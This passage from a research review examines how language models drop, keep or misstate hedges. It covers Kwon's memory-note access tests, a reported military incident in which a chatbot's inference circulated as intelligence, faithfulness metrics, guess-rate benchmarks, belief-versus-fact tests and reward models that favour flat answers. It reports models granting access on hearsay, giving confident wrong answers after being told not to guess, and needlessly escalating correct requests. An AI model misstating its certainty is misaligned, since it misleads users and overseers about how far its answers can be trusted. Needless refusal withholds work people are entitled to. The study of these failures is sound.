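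### The weak effect of "reportedly"

FactBank treats "reportedly" as leaving the writer uncommitted to the claim, but four of the five models acted on claims marked this way exactly as they did on claims stated flatly. In a smaller test of three models, "sources say" also made no difference. Other hearsay markers had uneven effects. With "I heard", Sonnet 4.6 made no wrong grants, while Llama made as many as with no marker.

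Kwon then examined the explanations the models gave for granting requests after reading "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases and granted the request anyway. A model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached a decision, but this suggests that some models overlook the word, while others notice it but accept weak evidence.

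Stronger models may do better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5 percent of requests across three hearsay phrasings, compared with 27 to 54 percent for the five models in the table. But even a model that interprets "reportedly" correctly can't act on it if the memory product has deleted the word.

### Why a label and a warning both disappointed

If a memory product has no way to separate reliable claims from unreliable ones, a developer could mark all its notes "unverified". With mem0's notes about Alice, this label cut wrong grants of access from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. According to Kwon's summary, agents ignore the label. That overstates these results, but it is accurate for GPT-4o mini and Qwen in another of the access tests, where the label had no effect on either model.

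The label also led the models to pass requests to a human when the note was right and they had enough information to decide. Haiku 4.5 did this for 74 percent of the requests with a correct note, and Sonnet 4.6 for 42 percent.

The same label worked much better beside the user's original words. Four models then wrongly granted at most 6 percent of requests, although Qwen's rate stayed at 72 percent. Kwon's explanation is that a model can easily separate a label from the confident sentence next to it and act on the sentence alone. Kwon recommends writing the doubt into the claim itself.

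A stronger warning said that the note was unreliable and "must not be trusted", and told the agent to make no decision that depended on it. Wrong grants in the access tests fell to zero, but every model also left every request undecided when the note was correct. This was predictable because the note was the agent's only evidence, so the warning applied to every request. A company that put this warning on every note would get no benefit from storing them.

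Kwon got better results with an instruction to keep hedges and attributions in the notes, which cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45 to 10 percent. The agent sent 70 percent of requests based on hearsay to a human, up from 35 percent, but it still acted on statements that were originally worded confidently.

### What a second source changed

In another test, the agent could compare its note with a directory of current clearances. The note listed Alice as an admin, but the directory listed her as a viewer. All three models tested decided every request correctly without passing any to a human. They also followed the directory when the prompt presented the note as plain fact. Kwon advises against basing any important decision on a single remembered claim.

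That advice is sensible, but this test of it was easy because the directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative. An agent with such a directory doesn't need the note, but in ordinary work the second source may be just as old as the first. The result also qualifies Kwon's claim that agents ignore sources, since the agents did take the source into account when two sources conflicted.

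Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, invented all the scenarios, and some of the tests used only a handful of conversations. The percentages therefore can't show how often stored notes mislead agents in real offices. Few companies should let an agent decide from its memory of a chat who may open a file, and Kwon doesn't recommend it. Kwon used this setting to make the agent's reliance on a note easy to see.

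### A chatbot's guess about a ship

A case from the US military, if the reporting is right, shows how an inference can pass for established intelligence in practice. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

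Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes how CNN's sources describe the incident. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a conclusion, which the analyst then used AI again to turn into a standard intelligence report. Officials found the mistake when they looked at the underlying intelligence, while military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

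The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. Nothing indicates that the chatbot hedged its answer, so this isn't a known case of a hedge such as "may" being dropped. The report's readers apparently didn't know that a chatbot had inferred the cargo. A sentence saying so, the kind of source description that ICD 203 asks for, might have prompted the check before the planes took off.

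Retellings of the story differ over who made the mistake. Schuler writes that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays the same CNN report, attributes the error to the analyst in its summary line.

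## Do a model's own hedges match what it knows?

Someone who asks a chatbot when a company opened its first factory usually gives it no source document, so a "probably" in the answer comes from the model rather than from a source. Such a hedge is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence. To test this, researchers need one number for that confidence and another for how much certainty the wording expresses.

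### Asking the same question twenty times

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that most later studies use. It relies on the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random and can therefore answer the same question differently each time. If the answers agree, its confidence is high, and if they scatter, its confidence is low. The method has four steps:

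1. The model answers a question, and a second model, acting as judge, extracts each claim in the answer.
2. The first model answers the same question another 20 times.
3. The judge checks which of the new answers contradict the claim. The confidence, conf(A), is the share that do not.
4. The judge estimates the decisiveness, dec(A), which is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone.

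For an answer with *n* claims, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence exactly. The score falls if the model sounds too sure or too doubtful.

Suppose a user asks when Corvo opened its first factory, and the model answers "1962". Of ten further answers, six give 1962, one gives "the early 1960s" and three give 1958. "The early 1960s" doesn't contradict 1962, so seven of the ten are compatible with the claim and the confidence is 0.7. The table shows how three wordings would score, using plausible values for their decisiveness.

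| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It opened in 1962. | 1.0 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| It probably opened in 1962. | 0.7 | 1 − 0 = 1.0 |
| It might have been 1962, but I'm really not sure. | 0.3 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The true year plays no part in the calculation. If the factory opened in 1958, "probably 1962" still scores 1.0.

An answer can also score higher by including claims that nobody doubts. "Corvo is a manufacturer, and it opened its first factory in 1962" contains two claims. If all ten answers agree on the first, its gap is 0, and the whole answer scores 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85, even though the date sounds just as certain as before.

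Repeated sampling can also record high confidence in a wrong answer, because a model that learned a common error in training will repeat it every time. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which describes a way to add suitable hedges to finished answers, found repeated sampling the most robust signal it evaluated, but notes that sampling several answers for each question takes significant compute.

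### What counts as a good score?

A plain average of these scores would overrate a model tested on easy questions. A model that never hedges would score 0.9 if its confidence averaged 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence and gives each band equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on cMFG.

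Researchers tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions and scored how well each model's hedging matched its uncertainty. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Most scores barely changed when the prompt asked for hedges on uncertain answers. The best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and failed to hedge others that they kept changing.

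The score of 0.5 that Yona and colleagues expect from wording unrelated to confidence, which later papers also use, is too low a baseline. Suppose a model presents every answer as a fifty-fifty guess, so its decisiveness is always 0.5. If its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is 0.25 and the model scores 0.75, although readers can't use its hedges to judge which answers to trust. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges in the right places, unless other evidence shows that its wording varies with its confidence.

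### Better prompts

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Simple instructions raised scores by as much as 0.2, and the exact wording made little difference.

The team then wrote prompts that describe the model as highly sensitive to its own confidence and give examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a question set covering many obscure people and works, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction and 0.75 with these prompts. With the examples but not the description, it scored about 0.69, so the examples account for roughly two thirds of the gain. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple instruction 83 percent of the time.

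The judges' preference is encouraging, but always hedging at fifty-fifty would also score 0.75. The score alone can't show how much of the improvement came from hedging in the right places and how much from wording claims closer to fifty-fifty throughout.

Liu and colleagues also tried three existing methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy. One had mixed effects, and the other two cut the faithfulness scores to between 0.10 and 0.29. A developer who has improved a model's calibration therefore still has to check whether its wording reflects the improved numbers.

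### Training a model on its own doubts

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, has produced better evidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each training question ten times, measured how far the answers agreed, and added a matching hedge to each answer. Confidence between 0.4 and 0.55 became "possible", between 0.55 and 0.7 became "likely", and above 0.9 became "certain". They then trained the model on these hedged answers. They didn't need to supply correct answers, because the aim was only to match the wording to the model's own consistency.

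The score of OLMo2 13B, a small open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA. The score reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets not used in training. The share of correct answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

These hedges carry information. The trained model used the whole range from "impossible" to "certain", and assigning the same hedges at random would have given a PopQA score of only about 0.63 (taking each hedge at the middle of its range).

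The wording is less successful. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without a hedge. When instructed to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it couldn't be certain, although it was answering from memory without consulting IMDb. The trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. That reflects its low confidence, but it is a strange reply to a question that didn't mention Elsley.

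In more than half of its answers on PopQA, the trained model called its own suggestion "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reader will take "It is impossible that Elsley directed the film" as a denial, which FactBank would label CT− (certainly not the case). But the model had only failed to settle on a name and had no evidence against Elsley, so the correct label is Uu (uncommitted) and the natural wording is "I don't know". That wording earns no credit in the score, because Yona and colleagues' method leaves out questions that a model declines to answer.

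Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. They tested it only on short factual questions, not on summaries or long answers.

### Does "perhaps" mean the same thing each time?

A model might use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.8. Readers would misunderstand it at first, but if the model were consistent, they could learn what its hedges mean, or a program could translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in all the sentences that contained it.

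Within one dataset, that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. So someone who had learned what a model's "perhaps" means in trivia questions would interpret it less accurately in science questions.

The averages for different hedges were also close together, and for most of these models the order of the hedges varied between datasets. The order looked more stable when Liu and Cohan included sentences with no hedge as a category. Without that category, the average correlation between the rankings on different datasets, where 1 means the same order, fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, although one smaller Qwen model kept its ranking. For most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether a hedge is present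 but not much from which hedge it is. This fits Duan and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4o was right more often when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely".

When Liu and Cohan gave four models a MetaFaith-style prompt, the average confidence behind different hedges became more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29 to 13 percent of the average. We would expect this if part of MetaFaith's gain in faithfulness scores came from middling language.

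Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, express their confidence better. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match between its hedges and its knowledge, and that prompts which had helped other models mostly failed. But in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) cite two earlier studies in which reasoning models did express their confidence better.

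This is difficult partly because nobody can observe a model's internal confidence directly. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways for each step of a model's reasoning. The table shows the results for one model, QwQ-32B, on a set of very hard expert questions.

| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence from the model's internal states | 0.82 |
| Confidence from repeated sampling | 0.70 |
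| Confidence from the probabilities of its words | 0.61 |
| Decisiveness of its wording | 0.55 |
| Share of final answers that were correct | 0.11 |

The model's wording was about right by the last of the three estimates, but it hedged far too much by the first. The accuracy figure isn't strictly comparable, because a model can take many valid steps and still reach a wrong answer. Still, a user who read reasoning that sounded 60 to 80 percent sure would probably expect more than one correct answer in nine, even if the wording matched the model's confidence.

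### Hesitation as a style

Some hedging phrases in model-written text may reflect no particular doubt. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study separates markers that tie a claim to evidence or a degree of likelihood, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but doesn't show what the uncertainty is about. A closing remark that something "remains an open question" can be performed hesitancy if the essay never explains what is missing.

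The models' essays had a marker of performed hesitancy about once every nine sentences, compared with about once every 18 in both groups of human essays. The models used the more useful kind of marker at a rate between those of the experts and the other writers. The models left the main question unresolved in 24 percent of their essays, compared with 3 percent for the experts.

Bakhshi combines these counts into a score for rhetoric that outruns the evidence:

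divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

Each quantity is a rate per sentence. The models averaged 0.017 and the experts 0.009. Genuine markers occur only about 0.2 to 0.3 times per sentence, so the divisor stays close to 1.2 or 1.3, and an essay that tied twice as many claims to evidence would hardly improve its score. In practice, the formula mostly measures how often ornate phrasing and vague doubt occur in the same essay.

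The comparison isn't quite fair to the models either, because they were prompted to "engage honestly with uncertainty" and the human writers were not. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced the performed hesitancy, but it could as easily have encouraged it. A language model did the labeling, without a full check against human judgments. The study is useful mainly as a warning against counting hedges, since a text can contain plenty of them and still not show the reader which claims are weak.

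### How often do current models guess?

The most up-to-date figures on how models handle gaps in their knowledge come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), originally had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that no answer is better than a wrong one. A grading model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted.

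The firm's "hallucination rate" is in effect a guess rate:

guess rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

It covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The table gives figures from fall 2026, with the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and setting | Guess rate, percent |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59 |
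| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4 |

The GPT figure is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon on its high setting are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The other two Gemini figures are from the firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from the same page, which shows that the model got 79 percent of the questions right and had a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12 percent wrong, out of the 21 percent it failed to answer correctly, which gives a rate of 12/21, or about 57 percent. Rounding could move this by about six points either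 way.

When some of the strongest models don't have the right answer, they still give a wrong one about half the time, even after being told not to guess. Gemini's low figures show that this isn't inevitable.

### Why a guess rate doesn't measure hedging

The correct answer to one of the test's questions, about the heating value of coal coke, is 24.8. "It is 28.0" counts as incorrect. "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not at all sure" should also count as incorrect, because a response is "not attempted" only if it gives no answer. The hedged answer is much less harmful to a user.

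The guess rate doesn't measure hedging. A model that never refused could have a rate of 100 percent even if it faithfully hedged every wrong answer, and one that always refused when in doubt would have a rate of zero even if it never hedged. The rate also depends on the instruction to hold back, so it doesn't show what a model does in an ordinary chat, where nobody has told it that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

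A high guess rate also does not mean many wrong answers. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16 percent of the questions right and had a guess rate of 26 percent, so it answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly (26 percent of the other 84). Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice that guess rate but gets only about 12 in 100 wrong, even on a newer version of the test from which Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

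Refusing has a drawback too, because the model also withholds correct answers. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To bring the errors down to 5 percent, it would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers, because right and wrong answers often have similar confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have this problem. If it assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time, its confidence can't help anyone pick out the errors.

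They propose that a model should hedge such answers, and that "hallucination" should mean only a confident error. This is sensible as long as the hedges vary with the model's confidence, because a user who sees "I think" on every answer will soon ignore it. The studies of "perhaps" and similar words suggest that hedges don't yet vary very much with confidence.

### What should a hedge report?

All of these tests use questions with a known answer, so the only uncertainty is whether the model has that answer. In news, though, sometimes nobody outside a company knows whether an event has happened.

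Take again the trade newsletter that reports Arden's purchase of Corvo, and the model that puts the chance of it at 30 percent. This time the newsletter cites an unnamed source, and neither company has commented. The model can still be 99 percent sure that the rumor exists, since the newsletter is in front of it. If a user asks whether Arden has bought Corvo, the model could answer in several ways:

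| Answer | What the reader still doesn't know |
| --- | --- |
| Arden may have bought Corvo. | who doubts it, and why |
| I'm about 30 percent sure that Arden has bought Corvo. | what the estimate rests on |
| One trade newsletter reports the purchase, citing an unnamed source. Neither company has confirmed it. | how believable the model finds the report |
| One trade newsletter reports the purchase, citing an unnamed source. Neither company has confirmed it, and I doubt it, because Arden's chief executive has ruled out buying competitors. | whether the newsletter's source is right |

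The faithfulness formula can score a careful report of a rumor as underconfident. Suppose the model gives the third answer all ten times. If the judge extracts the claim that a newsletter reports the purchase, confidence and decisiveness are both 1, and the answer gets full marks. If the judge instead extracts the claim that Arden has bought Corvo, confidence is still 1 because none of the ten answers contradicts it. But a reader might put the chance of the purchase at 40 percent from the wording, so decisiveness is 0.4 and the answer scores only 0.4. Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model gives an answer, which matches its confidence in the event only if the answer says whether the event happened. To estimate confidence in the purchase itself, a researcher could make the model answer yes or no many times and count the answers.

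An answer about an unconfirmed event should start with the state of the evidence. The reader can check that a newsletter made the claim and that the companies have not commented, but can't check a model's estimate of 30 percent. The model's view is still worth including when it rests on something the reader may not know, such as the chief executive's interviews. The fourth answer gives the evidence, the model's view and the reason for its doubt, so a reader who knows that Arden has a new chief executive can discount that doubt.

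Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is not enough because a model can be uncertain for different reasons, and they want the hedge to show which reason applies. Their examples are "It depends on what you meant by X" and "I do not recall X". An unconfirmed report calls for a third kind of wording, because a user can look up a well-known fact that the model lacks but has to wait if nobody has confirmed the event.

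A model can also mistake its own lack of information for a lack of confirmation. Suppose Arden bought Corvo years ago and the model has no record of it. "The purchase is unconfirmed" would be false, even if the model's confidence is low. The model could accurately write "I have no information about a purchase" whether or not one took place.

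## Why is the marking lost?

A model that turns "Arden may buy Corvo" into "Arden will buy Corvo" might have missed the "may", or its training data might have made the purchase look certain. It might have cut a hedge to save space, or followed the flat style of business news. It might also have learned from people who preferred confident answers. Several of these explanations can be right at once, but they predict different errors:

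| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Models don't recognize epistemic status | They also fail when asked directly how certain an event is |
| Prior knowledge overrides the source | Claims the model accepts get stronger, and claims it rejects get weaker |
| Shortening removes hedges | Rewrites as long as their sources keep the same certainty |
| Models imitate flat genres | Hedges vanish from news-style text but survive in genres that hedge, such as academic prose |
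| Training on human preferences rewards confidence | A model loses more hedges after this training than before it |

### Can models tell a possible event from a fact?

In 2024, models often couldn't distinguish confirmed events from possible ones. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels the factuality of 112,276 events, the largest such collection. It uses FactBank's labels without the "probable" grade. The table shows GPT-4's results on a sample of 2,000 events when given five worked examples and step-by-step instructions.

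| Label | Share of all events, percent | Share that GPT-4 found, percent | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happened (CT+) | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| Did not happen (CT−) | 2.1 | 39.2 | 42.6 |
| Possibly happened (PS+) | 3.5 | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Possibly did not happen (PS−) | 0.5 | 23.5 | 21.6 |
| Uncommitted (Uu) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

GPT-4's average F1 was 42.8. The best score, 47.6, came from a much smaller model trained for the task. The two rarest labels cover less than 1 percent of events but make up two fifths of these averages, and without them GPT-4 would have averaged about 62. Still, it missed four in ten of the events that were only possible. It was worse at picking out the words that showed an event's status, with an F1 of 19.5.

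GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models do better on comparable tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average F1 of 78.6 on Du and colleagues' clinical snippets, though that test was easier because the snippets were short and each level came up equally often. Accuracy stayed at about 80 percent when the model classified up to five snippets at once, so the number of hedges in a document doesn't necessarily confuse a model by itself.

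Models have also become much better at tracking what each person in a conversation knows and believes. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports strict combined scores on one such test. GPT-4 once had the best result, 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and people score 87.5.

Better recognition hasn't solved the problem. In Belem and colleagues' science news task, recent large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still changed the certainty of 46 to 70 percent of findings.

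### Belief, knowledge and fact

Some markers show what a person believes instead of how likely an event is, as in "Mary believes that Arden bought Corvo". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark for such sentences with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Some tasks ask a model to verify a claim, and others ask whether the user or a third person holds a belief. The tasks that are hardest to follow nest one person's knowledge inside another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows".

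Whether someone holds a belief doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, although the capital is Canberra.

The version that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the user's beliefs fell from 98.2 percent when the belief was true to 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4. Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025) gives averages for models released before GPT-4o, in May 2024, and for GPT-4o and later ones:

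| Measure, percent | Older models | Newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in verifying true claims | 84.8 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy in verifying false claims | 71.5 | 91.5 |
| Drop in acknowledging the user's belief when it is false | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Drop in acknowledging a third person's belief when it is false | 15.5 | 1.6 |

On KaBLE, newer models correctly confirmed a third person's false belief about 95 percent of the time, but they confirmed the user's own false belief only 62.6 percent of the time. Most news summaries report what third persons said or believe, so these results give little reason to think that newer models fail to recognize attributions there. The weakness with users' false beliefs is more worrying in an assistant that takes notes on what its user thinks.

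### When a model's own knowledge gets in the way

A later study suggests that models interpret "I believe" correctly but answer whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten openly available models the KaBLE questions about the user's beliefs, replacing "believe" with 18 different expressions. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 percent of the answers mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest.

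That alone doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, since the questions that invite fact-checking might also be harder. Nguyen and Salim therefore added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims, in percent.

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
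| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Adding one instruction raised accuracy by 32 points for the first group, so the models could do the task. But they tended to check facts instead, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. Even permission to fact-check helped a little, perhaps because it drew attention to the difference between the two questions.

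The researchers also reduced the attention that each model gave to the claim while it answered. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed 71 percent of users' false beliefs, up from 59 percent, and remained almost as good at checking the same claims. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects, so this is evidence about one model.

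A model's prior knowledge can also interfere with its use of a source, even when nobody mentions a belief. *GMTW-Ro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in Romanian, reports that models readily answered questions about a supplied text when it agreed with what they knew, but consistently struggled when it didn't. ChatGPT's headlines about climate change and vaccines fit this pattern, as does its denial that the United States had captured Maduro.

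The evidence is weak, though, that a model's prior beliefs explain the loss in ordinary rewriting. In tests by Belem and colleagues, a model's agreement with a scientific finding barely correlated with how much it changed the finding's certainty (about −0.1, where 0 means no relationship). Few of those findings would contradict a model's firm beliefs, so the test may have missed an effect that appears only with well-known falsehoods. But models also drop hedges from X-ray reports, where they have no prior beliefs about the patient. Prior beliefs probably explain some striking errors but little of the everyday loss.

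### Do hedges go to save words?

A hedge is easy to cut because the sentence usually stays grammatical without it, and a short headline has to leave something out. But shortening can't be the whole cause, since changing "may buy" to "will buy" doesn't save a word. The inflation that Belem and colleagues measured also persisted in rewrites as long as their sources, though it was more common in shorter ones.

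In the study by Du and colleagues, the models kept the source's certainty more often in summaries for clinicians, which had to be concise, than in plain-language versions for patients, which did not. This weakly suggests that saving words is not the main cause of the loss, though there are doubts about the study's scoring. In Kolagar and Zarcone's older study, summaries even had more uncertain expressions per 100 words than the articles.

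The link between length and inflation is also only a correlation. A better experiment would give a model the same text with several length limits. It would also compare how often the model cuts hedges with how often it cuts other optional words, which none of these studies did. If a model cut "probably" more often than "small" or "in mice", it would be treating hedges as less important than other details.

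### Do models copy the flat style of news?

News writers often state findings without the researchers' caveats, and models have learned from a lot of news. When Belem and colleagues asked five models to write up findings in the style of the *New York Times* instead of paraphrasing them, distortion rose in all five, by 5 to 27 percentage points. The models were given the same findings in both tasks, and differences in length didn't fully account for the rise.

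It is less clear that models are imitating what they have read. They changed how certain findings sounded more often than human-written news stories about the same findings did, though the journalists worked under different conditions. In the news task, GPT-5.4 weakened about twice as many findings as it strengthened, which a model imitating confident journalism would not do.

The academic abstracts are a better test, since academic writers hedge by convention and the prompts for those tasks told the models to preserve the academic tone. A model that followed the genre's conventions should have kept the hedges or even added some. Yet the five models strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them, which imitation of news can't explain.

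Du and colleagues suggest a broader version of this explanation, that models learned from text whose writers had often removed hedges to simplify it. Such text could include plain-language writing as well as news. The researchers consider this a plausible reading of their results, but they did not examine any training data. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on hedged text and one on the same text without its hedges, and compare their rewrites.

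### Do people and judges reward flat answers?

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. First, a base model learns to predict text. The developers then train it on examples of good answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

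Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different training stages to find where models become overconfident. When asked to show how certain they were, the base models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the models with RLHF did the reverse. A GPT-3 version that had been through only the first two stages behaved like the base model, which suggests that the change came with RLHF.

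They then gave an open reward model questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with the opening of a reply. Its average scores were:

| Opening | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain, as in "It's" | 4.03 |
| Confident, as in "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Uncertain, as in "I think it's" | −1.86 |

The replies gave no city, so the scores can't reflect whether an answer was right. The reward model scored plain statements higher than even emphatic ones. A chatbot trained with it would learn to write "Arden bought Corvo" rather than "Arden definitely bought Corvo", which matches the flat assertions in Du's clinical rewrites.

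The human choices that such reward models learn from show a much smaller bias against uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02 percent of the texts that people rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. People may have rejected some of the hedged texts for inaccuracy. In another part of the same study, models' hedged answers to exam questions were right 32 percent of the time and their confident answers 53 percent, though the rated texts may not have followed the same pattern.

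*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to the same response, so only the confidence could affect which version the reward models preferred. They consistently preferred the version with the higher score, even for responses that people had originally rejected. The paper tested stated scores rather than words like "may".

LLM judges can have the same bias, and developers often use them in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers changed how five models graded them against a reference. People had already marked the answers as right or wrong. Llama 3 8B accepted 95 percent of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 48 percent when they were hedged. For Llama 3 70B, the figure fell only from 95 to 92 percent.

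The same bias against hedged answers can look like good judgment if a test contains many wrong answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 47 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87 percent when they were hedged. Human judges didn't show this bias on the same kind of task. This is consistent with the results on human preferences, because a rater asked which answer is better can prefer the plain one without thinking the hedged one is wrong.

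The effect was weaker in larger judges, so current ones may be less affected. Some developers still discourage hedges on purpose, however. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, reduces the reward for captions that contain too many words like "possibly" or "may be":

new reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A caption of 150 to 300 words may contain one to three hedges without a penalty. Five hedges over the limit would multiply the reward by about 0.61. The penalty is meant to stop a model from avoiding errors by hedging everything, which is a sensible aim. But the formula counts hedges without checking whether they are justified, so a caption that rightly hedges about a blurry photograph could lose reward.

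Other explanations go beyond the experimental evidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one with hedges, and that models learn to produce what looks like knowledge. Pablo Haya Coll, a language researcher who commented on the KaBLE paper for Science Media Centre Spain, cites an OpenAI study that attributes overconfident answers to evaluations that reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither source tested what happens to the hedges in a document.

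Zhou's experiments also concerned answers to questions. Belem and colleagues point out that such work doesn't establish the cause of distortion in rewriting. To test for the cause, someone would have to give the same documents to a base model and its later versions and compare how many hedges each kept. A base model needs worked examples to paraphrase, but that is a small obstacle.

### Which explanations survive?

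Shortening can be only part of the cause, because distortion remains even when the text keeps its length. Poor recognition can't be the whole cause either, because models are better at classifying uncertainty than at preserving it.

A rough calculation shows how much recognition might explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged 21.6 percent of Du's snippets. When it rewrote whole documents, it failed to keep the right level for 54 to 61 percent of the conditions that still appeared. If every misjudgment had caused one of these failures, misjudgments would account for at most

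21.6 / 54 ≈ 0.4

or two fifths of them. The true share could be higher if the model recognizes hedges less well in long documents than in short snippets, or much lower if the scoring of the snippets was too strict.

Recognition could still matter, because a model that identifies a hedge when a question points to it may overlook the same hedge while writing. In Kwon's access-control tests, some models seemed to overlook "reportedly", while one noticed it but acted on the claim anyway.

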